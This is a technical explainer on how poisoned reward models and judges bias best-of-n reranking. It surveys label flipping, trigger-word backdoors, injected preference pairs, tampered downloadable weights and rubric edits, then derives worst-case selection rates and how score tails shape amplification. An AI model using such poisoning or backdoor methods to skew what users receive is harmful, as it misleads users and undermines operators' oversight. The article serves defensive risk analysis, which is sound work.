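# How a poisoned reward score reaches the output through best-of-n reranking

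## What best-of-n reranking is and how its score gets poisoned

Best-of-n reranking is a method for getting better answers from a language model. The system draws several answers to one prompt, a second program scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Part of the method's appeal is its simplicity, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model. But anyone who can shift the score can change which answer the user gets, and the basic method has no later step to correct the choice.

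The language model that writes the candidates is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible answers, so sampling it repeatedly gives different answers. The *scorer* ranks those answers. The classic scorer is a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Other systems use a language model as a judge, or a verifier that returns pass or fail, for instance by running a program's tests.

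Developers often build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing its last layer with one that produces a single value. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which an annotator (a person or another model) has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual training objective rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt x with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

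−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap into a probability. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 2 points. The loss is then about 0.13. Swap the two labels and the same scores cost about 2.13, so training pushes hard to reverse them. The formula takes every label as given and has no term for whether the annotator was honest.

With a policy and a scorer in hand, the algorithm is short:

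1. Draw n answers to the prompt, independently, from the policy.
2. Compute the score of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines the method this way and notes that each additional answer adds less than the one before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 as the typical range for n. At n = 1 the scorer has no influence. As n grows, it has more candidates to choose from, but according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a larger n helps only if the candidates are diverse and the selector is reliable.

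### Where the method is in use

Software engineering offers some of the clearest public examples of best-of-n reranking. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that single attempts solved an average of 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. It also reported a score of 82.0%, which it reached by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke the visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to make the final choice from the rest. The gain came from the filter and the scoring model together.

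OpenHands, an open-source project for coding agents, has published its scorers, which it calls critics. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) reported a rise from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five, with no change to the underlying agent. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested later critics on 148 problems where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed. Choosing at random gave a success rate of 57.9%, and the best critic reached 73.8%. A critic trained only on benchmark data reached only 45.6%, worse than choosing at random. Nobody had attacked that critic, but its errors were systematic, so selecting by its scores made the output worse.

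*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in mathematics, the NVIDIA system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. For each problem, the system ended its search with up to three finalist proofs, collected 48 model-written grades for each, and submitted the proof with the highest mean grade. The official graders gave its proofs for Problems 3 and 6 one point each, but the system's own verifier had scored them higher, as did a separate panel of models that graded the proofs after the contest. Averaging many grades reduces random noise but does little to correct an error that all the graders share. A poisoned scorer produces this kind of error if every grade comes from it.

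A product feature called "best-of-n" may leave the choice to the user instead of a scorer. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, quotes the company's announcement of a Best-of-N feature for its coding tool. The user looks at several answers and picks one, so that final step has no automatic ranking to corrupt.

Developers also use the method to make training data, by keeping the best of several answers and fine-tuning a model on them. *C2* (2026) draws 8 answers per prompt, selects the best with a reward model, and trains on the selected answers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws 4 per query and filters them, first for correctness, into about a million training examples. One scorer can serve both purposes. Wang, Chen and their co-workers used the same critic to rerank attempts and to pick fine-tuning data, though the fine-tuning raised the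 share of solved problems only from 46.6% to 47.8%.

Many teams do not train their own reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models, and one from the openly available Skywork series scored highest. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models after their initial pre-training, took its reward model from the same series. It used the model for reinforcement learning, but a downloaded reward model can also be used for best-of-n reranking. A corrupted one could end up in many systems whose operators never saw its training data.

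### How a score becomes corrupt

A *poisoned scorer* is one whose training data or weights someone has altered so that it overrates a certain kind of answer, such as one that praises a particular brand. An answer of that kind is a *target response*, and the extra score it receives is the *score bonus*. The known ways to poison a scorer differ mostly in how much the attacker has to control.

The least demanding way to poison the score is to flip preference labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) model an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels but cannot edit the answers being compared. The attacker might be a paid annotator, bribe annotators, or run fake user accounts. Manual review is a weak defence because preferences are subjective, and a dishonest label looks much like an honest label from someone with unusual taste.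 *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) stresses that the attacker can only use comparisons already in the dataset.

The effect of flipped labels depends heavily on the target. Wu's team, working on safety training for a 7-billion-parameter model, got close to 100% success with 0.3% of the data. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of labels to make a reward model favour long answers, but the share of test pairs in which the longer answer scored higher rose only from 41.5% to 50.2%. Accuracy on the safety task the model was meant to learn fell by about one point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

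Some annotators also write the prompts. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who adds a secret trigger word to prompts and then labels the more harmful answer as the better one. This attacker cannot choose what the model writes. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers dropped from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. This attack is difficult for a defender because the reward model behaves normally on every prompt without the trigger.

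Injecting new pairs gives the attacker more freedom, because they supply the answers as well as the label, typically by contributing to a public dataset that others download. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker has no control over how developers then use the data in training. In a weaker version, the attacker publishes text on the web and waits for someone to collect it, but can't choose the label or which pages end up in the dataset. *PoisonBench*, a 2025 benchmark that tested 22 language models, found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preference data and the size of the effect. It tested models trained on preferences, not scorers, so the finding is only a rough guide here.

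In the most complete form of poisoning, the attacker trains or modifies a scorer and publishes it for others to download. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, class this as full access because the attacker chooses the inputs, the labels and which examples to poison. In their experiments on language models acting as judges, it raised an adversary's mean score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5, whereas the web-page route inflated scores by about 20%. They consider the weight route less practical than the others, which looks optimistic for reward models, since teams routinely download them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that safe file formats stop malicious code from running when a model loads but do not prevent malicious behaviour in the weights, and that no standard integrity check exists across platforms. The attacker does not control who installs the scorer,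 what n they choose, or whether they train it further on clean data.

Judges can also be attacked through the written rubric that tells them how to grade. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes research in which edits to the rubric alone shifted a judge's preferences on chosen topics, while its results on benchmark validation sets stayed good. The edits required no access to the judge's weights or training data.

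None of these routes requires access to the policy. BadJudge, however, also gave the attacker control of the model under evaluation and trained that model to produce the trigger every time. An attacker has no such control when an operator reranks answers from a clean policy. The BadJudge scores therefore show how large a bonus can get, but not how often a clean policy would write anything that receives it.

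### Four candidates

Suppose a policy has written four answers to one prompt, and the second is a target response. The first column of numbers gives the scores from a clean scorer, and the other two give the scores after a bonus is added to the second answer only.

| Candidate | Clean score | With a bonus of 0.5 | With a bonus of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second (target response) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
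| Third | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Output** | **Third** | **Third** | **Second** |

The clean scorer ranks the target response last. A bonus of 0.5 lifts it into a tie for second place, which is a large ranking error, but the user still receives the same answer as before. An operator who logs only the delivered answers would see no sign of the error. A bonus of 1.0 puts the target response first, so the user receives it. The switch happens at 0.8, the gap between the clean scores of the target response and the top-ranked response. Above 0.8, the size of the bonus doesn't affect the output for this prompt, so a bonus of 5 would produce the same output as 1.0.

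The bonus therefore affects the output only if it changes which candidate ranks first. For a single prompt, the system delivers either the answer it would have chosen anyway or the whole target response, and a moderate bonus does not produce a blend of the two. If the other scores are unchanged, the delivered answer's clean score can be lower than the best candidate's by at most the size of the bonus, because a target response further behind would not have won. Here the shortfall is 0.8 for a bonus of 1.0.

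The gap to the best rival varies with each prompt and each fresh set of draws. If the third answer had scored 1.1 and the first 1.0, the bonus of 0.5 would have been enough. The outcome of any one request is all-or-nothing, so an operator needs to estimate how often the bonus is enough over many requests.

### Why the channel is direct

Best-of-n reranking uses a scorer to compare finished texts and returns one of them, without updating the model's weights. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) places it among methods that rely purely on how a system runs the model rather than on additional training. A poisoned scorer can therefore affect the first request it handles. In reinforcement learning on the same score, a bonus reaches users only after many small changes to the policy's weights.

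In the plain version, the damage is also easy to stop. The policy's weights haven't changed, so it is no more likely to write target responses than before. Replacing the poisoned scorer with a clean one removes the effect from the next request on; in the example, the same four candidates would again yield the third. The new scorer doesn't correct answers that users have already received or that someone has saved as training data. Once developers fine-tune the policy on answers the poisoned scorer selected, its weights carry part of the bias, and replacing the scorer doesn't remove that part.

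The scorer can only choose among the n candidates the policy generates. If none of them is a target response, even a very large bonus has no effect. The risk therefore depends on how often the clean policy produces target responses on its own and on the size of n.

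## Estimating the worst case: how often a target response can be selected as n grows

The upper bound on how often best-of-n selects a target response depends only on n, which the operator chooses, and the *sampling rate* p, which is the probability that a single answer drawn from the policy is a target response. The bound assumes that the scorer ranks every target response above every other answer, so calculating it doesn't require inspecting the scorer.

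Under that assumption, one target response among the candidates is enough to win, and the user receives something else only if all n draws miss. A single draw misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

P(the output is a target response) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

No scorer can exceed this figure, because the formula gives the probability that the candidates include at least one target response. Most scorers fall well below it. If the scores are unrelated to whether an answer is a target response, the output is one with probability p, the same as without selection. If the scorer ranks every target response last, one is selected only when all n draws are target responses, which has probability pⁿ. A bonus too small to beat every other candidate, or a pass/fail score that many ordinary answers also pass, gives a probability between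 these extremes.

The same ceiling follows from a general result in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Best-of-n returns a given answer with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than that answer and F⁻ is the chance that it scores lower. For a block of target responses at the top of the ranking, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − p, so the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

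| Sampling rate p | n = 4 | n = 32 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 80.6% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 27.5% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The *amplification factor* is the share of target responses among selected answers divided by their share among all sampled answers. In the worst case it equals

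[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term is the chance that all the earlier draws missed the target. There are n terms and none exceeds 1, so the amplification factor is at most n. The factor gets closer to n as the target gets rarer. At n = 32, it is 16 for a sampling rate of 5%, 27.5 for 1% and 31.5 for 0.1%.

If the policy writes the target response with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is the target reaches one half when (1 − p)ⁿ = ½, or at n of about 0.69/p. That is about 69 samples for a rate of 1% and 693 for 0.1%. At n = 64, the top of the typical range, a target with a 1% rate could be selected nearly half the time.

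The same calculation can set a limit on p, the rate at which the model samples target responses. An operator who uses n = 32 and wants target responses in fewer than 1% of outputs, whatever the scorer does, needs p below about 0.03%. If m independent draws contain no target response, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/m, so showing that p is that low would take nearly 10,000 draws without a target response.

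A scorer can reach this ceiling and still look accurate on average. Suppose p is 0.1% and the scorer's only error is a 1-point bonus on target responses, which is enough to rank them first. Its mean squared error over the policy's answers is only 0.001, yet 3.2% of the outputs at n = 32 are target responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the quality lost to scoring errors can grow with the square root of the product of n and this mean squared error. In the bad cases they construct, the errors fall on answers that the policy rarely writes but that are more likely to be among the candidates when n is larger. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to be an overestimate. Poisoning differs in that the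 attacker chooses which answers are overrated, rather than this happening by accident.

### The exploration barrier

Best-of-n has no *exploration barrier* in the sense that reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, a policy has to produce a rewarded answer during training before training can make that answer more common. Best-of-n does not need this discovery phase.

But the policy still has to generate the target response within the n draws for a single request, and failed draws don't improve the odds for the next request. Beirami and colleagues give a toy example with five possible answers, in which the best-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. As n grows, the output distribution levels off early and shifts again only when n approaches 10,000. At n = 100, the best-scoring answer appears in about 1% of requests.

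Huang and colleagues reach the same dependence by asking what best-of-n requires to find good answers. Their analysis relies on coverage, a measure of how much probability the policy already gives to the desired answers. For an attacker who wants target responses, their coverage coefficient is 1/p, and the number of draws required grows in proportion to it. A policy that rarely writes target responses therefore limits an attacker, just as one that rarely writes good answers limits an honest operator.

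The sampling rate depends on the prompt and the decoding settings as well as the model. Praise of a cola brand is far more likely after a prompt that asks for a soft drink recommendation than after one about fractions. A language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, but many systems sample each word only from the few dozen most likely options, which makes the rate for some answers exactly zero.

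Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the clean policy already produces the target in more than 5.3% of samples. This empirical threshold is a poor safety limit for reranking. It comes from policies whose own fine-tuning data contained target responses, and although every run above it succeeded, that doesn't establish that runs below it fail. They also measured success after three rounds of training on selected answers, and required target responses to make up at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. With their n of 32, the worst-case formula gives 10% in a single pass when the sampling rate is only 0.33%. Their poisoned reward models fell slightly short of the worst case, preferring target responses to good ordinary answers in about 80% to 95% of comparisons, so the real threshold for such models would be somewhat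 higher than 0.33%.

### Why an average sampling rate misleads

Each prompt has its own sampling rate p, and the formula applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose p is zero for half of all prompts and 2% for the other half. At n = 100, target responses make up none of the outputs in the first half and at most 87% in the second, or 43% overall. Applying the formula to the average p of 1% would give 63%, which is too high.

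The correct figure comes from averaging the misses rather than the rates. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives it as 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ], where E is the average over prompts. Because (1 − p)ⁿ curves upwards as a function of p, a spread of rates always leaves more misses than a single rate with the same average. Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that the simple formula is therefore an upper bound on the overall share, and that prompts with a rate of zero cap that share however large n is.

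The size of the gap depends on n. All four cases below have an average sampling rate of 1%.

| How the rate varies between prompts | n = 32 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 1% | 27.5% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Half at 2%, half at zero | 23.8% | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| One in ten at 10%, the rest at zero | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Smooth spread, mostly tiny rates | 13.7% | 21.7% | 37.3% |

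The smooth spread is a Beta distribution, a standard curve for rates between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. About half of its prompts have a rate below 0.01%. The target responses for these prompts appear only at very large n, so the overall share keeps rising, but slowly.

Real sampling data often look like this. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines repeated attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and to get harmful answers from several models on 159 prompts. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over prompts improved only as a power law, which is much slower, because a small fraction of prompts had extremely low success rates. The exception was Llama 3 8B in the harmful-answer tests, where attempts succeeded on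 every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very low-success prompts to slow the average. Neither dataset measured praise for a brand, but the rate of product mentions should vary between prompts at least as much, since most prompts have nothing to do with any given product.

Using the average overstates the share of target responses across all traffic and understates it on the prompts where they are common. In the half-and-half example, someone who asks the vulnerable kind of question gets a target response 87% of the time. The understatement is likely to matter more, because an attacker who sells soft drinks cares about soft drink questions.

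The remedy is to estimate p for each prompt or narrow topic, apply the formula there, and average the results. This takes more data than estimating one overall rate. For an overall rate, Bay and Yearick recommend adding prompts instead of drawing more samples per prompt; on the mathematics benchmarks they analysed, 10,000 samples of one problem carried about as much information on the benchmark average as two independent samples. But a few samples per prompt can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.001%, because both usually give a count of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution of rates to the counts, including the number of prompts with no successes, and calculate the curve for larger n from it.

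### Near-duplicate candidates

The formula also assumes independent draws. Some systems generate candidates that share a long opening or follow a common plan, and such candidates tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 32 candidates come in eight groups of four near-copies, and in each group either all four praise the brand or none do. The policy then has only eight independent chances to write a target response, so the *effective n* is 8. With a sampling rate of 1%, the ceiling falls from 27.5% to 7.7%.

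An operator can estimate the effective n for a prompt from logs. Let h be the share of batches that contain at least one target response. Solving h = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ for m gives

effective n = log(1 − h) / log(1 − p).

If p is 1% and 15% of the 32-candidate batches contain a target response, the effective n is about 16.

Repeated answers alone don't justify lowering n. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems by a small Llama model and found a median of only about 13 distinct final answers per problem. Across five separate sessions, however, the correlation between attempts at the same problem was about 0.0007 after accounting for the problem's difficulty. The attempts were practically independent, and answers repeated because the model had only a few likely ones for each problem. In such a case p already accounts for the repetition, and the formula holds with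 the full n.

Bay and Yearick's correction for correlated samples, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts, is easy to misapply here. It describes how precisely samples estimate an average rate, and the large correlations they report (0.4 to 0.6) come from differences in difficulty between problems. With ρ = 0.4 and n = 32, it gives 2.4 effective samples, so an operator who used it for a prompt with a 1% sampling rate would estimate the ceiling at 2.4% instead of 27.5%.

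Dependence between draws can also raise the risk. If a system asks the policy for 32 different answers, they may cover more brands, possibly including the attacker's. The chance of at least one target response can then exceed 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. As long as each draw on its own has probability p of being a target response, that chance still can't exceed np, the sum of the individual chances, so amplification is still at most n.

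An operator who knows what kind of target response to look for can avoid most of these corrections by measuring the worst case directly. The operator generates n candidates for each prompt in a representative set, using the production settings, and calculates the share of batches that contain at least one target response. This share estimates the worst-case selection rate and already accounts for variation between prompts and dependence between draws.

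### Distance from the policy

Work on best-of-n often bounds the *KL divergence* instead, which can be falsely reassuring. The KL divergence measures how far selection moves the output away from the policy. It is the average, over the outputs of best-of-n, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under best-of-n and its probability under the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

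For best-of-n there is a simple expression. Let u be the fraction of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore also the ratio between the two probabilities. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.6 nats at n = 4, 2.5 at n = 32 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The bound is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) state that the exact version assumes a continuous range of answers, each with its own score. When the policy often produces the same answers, the true distance can be far smaller than the bound.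 With two equally likely answers, it never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

The KL divergence grows slowly with n, but a rare answer can still become many times more common while adding little to it, because the divergence weights each log ratio by how often the answer appears in the output. Suppose a poisoned scorer puts target responses first and otherwise chooses at random. If the policy samples target responses 0.1% of the time and n = 32, they become 31.5 times as common, yet the whole output distribution moves by only 0.08 nats. An unpoisoned scorer that finely ranks every answer could move it by the full 2.5 nats, so by this measure the poisoned system would look closer to the policy than the clean one.

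As a rule of thumb from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), raising an answer's probability from q to a much larger but still small α adds about α log(α/q) nats of KL divergence. Even a huge ratio α/q adds little, because the formula takes its logarithm and multiplies it by the small factor α. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) favours the chi-squared divergence because it penalises large ratios much more heavily. In the example just given, the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1, is 0.93, while the KL divergence is 0.08.

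*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that staying close to a base policy keeps outcomes that are very unlikely under that policy very unlikely. Kwa and colleagues give an extreme example, a string of text that a reward model scored highly but whose log-probability under the policy was about −1,340. A policy that produced it just 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the base policy. A small distance therefore rules out gibberish of that kind, but ordinary praise for a brand is far more likely under the base policy.

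For best-of-n, the cap on amplification is a more useful guarantee than the limit on divergence from the policy. By itself, a divergence limit of 2.5 nats would allow a target response sampled 0.1% of the time to make up as much as 46% of outputs. With 32 independent draws, that response can make up at most 3.2%.

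## How the size of the bonus and the upper tail decide the result

The ceiling 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that a target response outranks every other answer. If the poisoned scorer adds only a limited bonus, an ordinary answer with a high enough score still wins. How often that happens depends on the size of the bonus and on how quickly answers become rarer as scores rise in the *upper tail*, the highest-scoring part of the distribution.

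The relevant size is the *net advantage*, the score bonus minus whatever a target response loses in quality. If a plug for a brand costs an answer 0.5 points and poisoning adds 1.5, the net advantage is 1. Suppose that each target response has the score of a random ordinary answer plus the net advantage a. For rare targets,

amplification factor = n × E[F(S + a)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here S is the score of a random ordinary answer, F(s) is the chance that an ordinary answer scores below s, and E is the average over S. A target response with score S + a beats its n − 1 rivals with probability F(S + a)ⁿ⁻¹. The factor n appears because any of the n draws may be the target. The formula gives 1 when the target has no advantage and n, the worst case, when the advantage is very large.

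### Where the winners come from

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe best-of-n through ranks. With u again as the fraction of the policy's answers that score below a given answer, let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. The average quality of the output is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The identity holds for any property of an answer, so Q(u) can also be the share of target responses at rank u. The integral then gives their share of the output. The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 32, half of all selected answers come from the top 2.1% of scores, and at n = 1,000, half come from the top 0.07%. For large n, the share of target responses among selected answers therefore approaches their share among answers above a very high score.

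That share depends on the ratio P(S > t − a) / P(S > t), where the numerator is the chance that a target response scores above t and the denominator is the chance that an ordinary answer does. Among responses scoring above t, target responses are overrepresented relative to their sampling rate by about this factor. How the ratio changes as t rises depends on the score distribution.

### Three score distributions

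The table applies the formula to rare targets with a net advantage of 1. The figures are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured in experiments. The win rate is the chance that a target response outscores one random ordinary answer.

| Ordinary scores | Win rate | n = 4 | n = 32 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 76% | 2.2 | 5.5 | 16.6 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 82% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
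| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 84% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

At n = 4, the three cases are hard to tell apart. By n = 1,000, the same advantage makes a target response nearly 17 times as common under normal scores but hardly more common under Pareto scores.

When scores are normally distributed, they become rare at an increasing rate towards the top, so a one-point bonus helps more when the competing scores are higher. Among responses that score 2, target responses are 4.5 times as common as their sampling rate would suggest, and among those that score 3, they are 12 times as common. The amplification factor keeps growing with n, though far more slowly than n.

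With exponential scores, each additional point makes an answer rarer by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A bonus of a given size therefore has the same effect at every score, and the amplification factor levels off as n grows.

A Pareto distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under an exponential distribution. The chance that an ordinary answer exceeds a score t is 1/t², and a one-point bonus multiplies that chance by (t/(t − 1))². This ratio is 2.25 at t = 3 but only 1.07 at t = 30, because one point is small compared with the gaps between top scores. The amplification factor therefore peaks at 2.7 near n = 7 and then falls back towards 1, so the poisoning has little effect when n is large.

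The ratio at the score that one in n ordinary answers exceeds is a close enough estimate for a first look. For normal scores, it is 6.2 at n = 32 and 18.3 at n = 1,000. For Pareto scores, it is 1.5 at n = 32 and 1.1 at n = 1,000.

Amplification also depends on the size of the net advantage, which is the bonus minus any loss in quality. With normal scores and n = 32, a net advantage of 0.5 gives an amplification factor of 2.6, an advantage of 2 gives 15.5, and an advantage of 3 gives 25.7, which is near the cap of 32. If the loss in quality exceeds the bonus, reranking makes the target response less common. At a net advantage of −0.5, users would see it about a third as often as the policy writes it.

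If the policy samples a target 1% of the time and scores are normally distributed, a net advantage of 1 makes the target about 5% of outputs at n = 32, where the ceiling is 27.5%. At n = 1,000, the target makes up roughly 15% of outputs, where the ceiling is over 99.9%. The ceiling is still the safe figure for an operator who knows nothing about the bonus, but it can be several times too high.

Gui and colleagues prove the same three-way split for a score that is the sum of a bounded true quality and an independent error. With normal errors, the quality of the output climbs towards the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose upper tail is exponential, it reaches a plateau, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the policy's average. The theorem describes poisoning if the net advantage replaces true quality and the ordinary score replaces the error. It also covers targets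 that are not rare. With an exponential tail of rate 1 and a net advantage of 1, the selected share approaches pe/(1 − p + pe), which is about 40% for a target that the policy samples 20% of the time.

Light tails help in their setting because best-of-n can then select for small differences in quality, but for the same mathematical reason it also selects for a small bonus in a poisoned reward score.

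The shape of the score distribution means little unless we know how the bonus behaves on the same scale, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Replacing every exponentially distributed score s with eˢ preserves that order, so the amplification factor stays at 2.7. But the new scores follow a Pareto distribution, and the bonus now multiplies a score by 2.7 instead of adding 1. Heavy-tailed scores dilute poisoning only if the bonus stays the same size while the gaps between top scores widen. The usual reward-model loss depends on the differences between scores, so a constant bonus is a natural first guess, but it isn't guaranteed.

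The limited evidence suggests that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used the Starling 7B reward model to score 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal with a longer tail on the low side. If the bonus is roughly constant, this suggests that amplification grows with n, though a sample can't establish that for every n. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until n approaches 1/δ. The 16,000 answers are therefore plenty for n = 32, but they contain hardly any information about the top 0.001% of scores, which matters as n approaches 100,000.

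### Why a pairwise win rate settles n = 2 but not n = 32

The win rates in the table are in the opposite order from the amplification factors at n = 32. The Pareto target beats a single ordinary answer most often but gains least from a large n.

With two draws, a rare target response competes with one ordinary answer, so its amplification factor is twice its win rate. With 32 draws, the same target response must outscore 31 ordinary answers. If V is the fraction of ordinary answers that score below a given target response, the win rate is the average of V, and the amplification factor with 32 draws is 32 times the average of V³¹. Distributions of V with the same average can have different averages of V³¹, so the win rate alone does not determine the amplification factor with 32 draws.

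At a win rate of 75%, the amplification factor can be anywhere from 0.004 to 24. It is lowest when every target response lands exactly at the 75th percentile of ordinary answers, because such a response almost never beats all 31 rivals. It is highest when three target responses in four land at the very top and the fourth lands at the very bottom. Even at a win rate of 95%, the factor can still be as low as 6.5.

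For ordinary errors, pairwise accuracy is a better guide than this range suggests. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of scores held worse answers than the average, and all six were on a set of programming problems. Three of the reward models there did harm at every n above 1. Starling-7B, for example, lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points by n = 32. Low pairwise accuracy predicted where a smaller n would help almost as well as a measurement of the top scores did, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.98. (The AUC is 1 for perfect prediction and 0.5 for guessing.)

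Poisoning weakens that reassurance because rare target responses hardly affect pairwise accuracy or mean squared error. Gui and colleagues also simulated normally distributed errors that were largest on the worst answers. In four of those simulations, quality rose and then fell as n grew, and in the worst of them it ended below the quality of a randomly chosen answer. Pairwise accuracy still reached 83% in one of the four. An attacker can aim for this pattern of errors, which would arise only by accident in an unpoisoned scorer.

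### Competing tails

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat selection as a contest between correct and incorrect answers. They study ordinary scoring errors, with no attacker, on problems with checkable answers. If a fraction p of the answers are correct, n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the best score among the correct answers exceeds the best score among the incorrect ones.

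Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes how fast those two best scores grow. Yano and colleagues compared them and proved that, as n grows, accuracy approaches 100% if the correct group's upper tail dominates and zero if the incorrect group's does. In the critical case between the two, accuracy settles at an intermediate value.

If a group's scores are normally distributed, the best of m draws from it is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m), where μ is the group's mean and σ its spread. Because σ multiplies a term that grows with m, the group with the larger spread has the higher top score once n is large enough, even if its mean is lower. The means decide the result only when the spreads are equal.

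The step from n = 1 to n = 2 depends only on how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. Combining it with the behaviour at large n gives four typical patterns.

| Correct beats incorrect in a pair | Dominant upper tail | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Correct | Rises |
| Less than half the time | Correct | Falls, then recovers |
| More than half the time | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
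| Less than half the time | Incorrect | Falls |

Khalaf and colleagues list the same four scenarios. True quality under best-of-n can turn more than once as n grows, although they state that it has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the score, plus the top 0.01%. The chance of a good output is then 45% at n = 1, 75% at n = 4, 2% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 50,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker claim, that the curve has no more turns than quality has as a function of score rank.

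For the third pattern in the table, Yano and colleagues estimate where the incorrect group catches up:

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

The subscript c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the correct answers' mean is 1 point higher and the incorrect answers' spread is 0.4 larger, n* is about 23. This is only a rough guide because the formula uses an approximation for large n. In an exact calculation with half the answers correct, and spreads of 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for incorrect ones, accuracy climbs from 50% at n = 1 to about 67% near n = 8. It is still 63% at n = 32, but drops below 40% by n = 1,000. The two groups' average best scores are equal only at about n = 200. At every n, a correct answer outscores an incorrect one in 72% of pairs.

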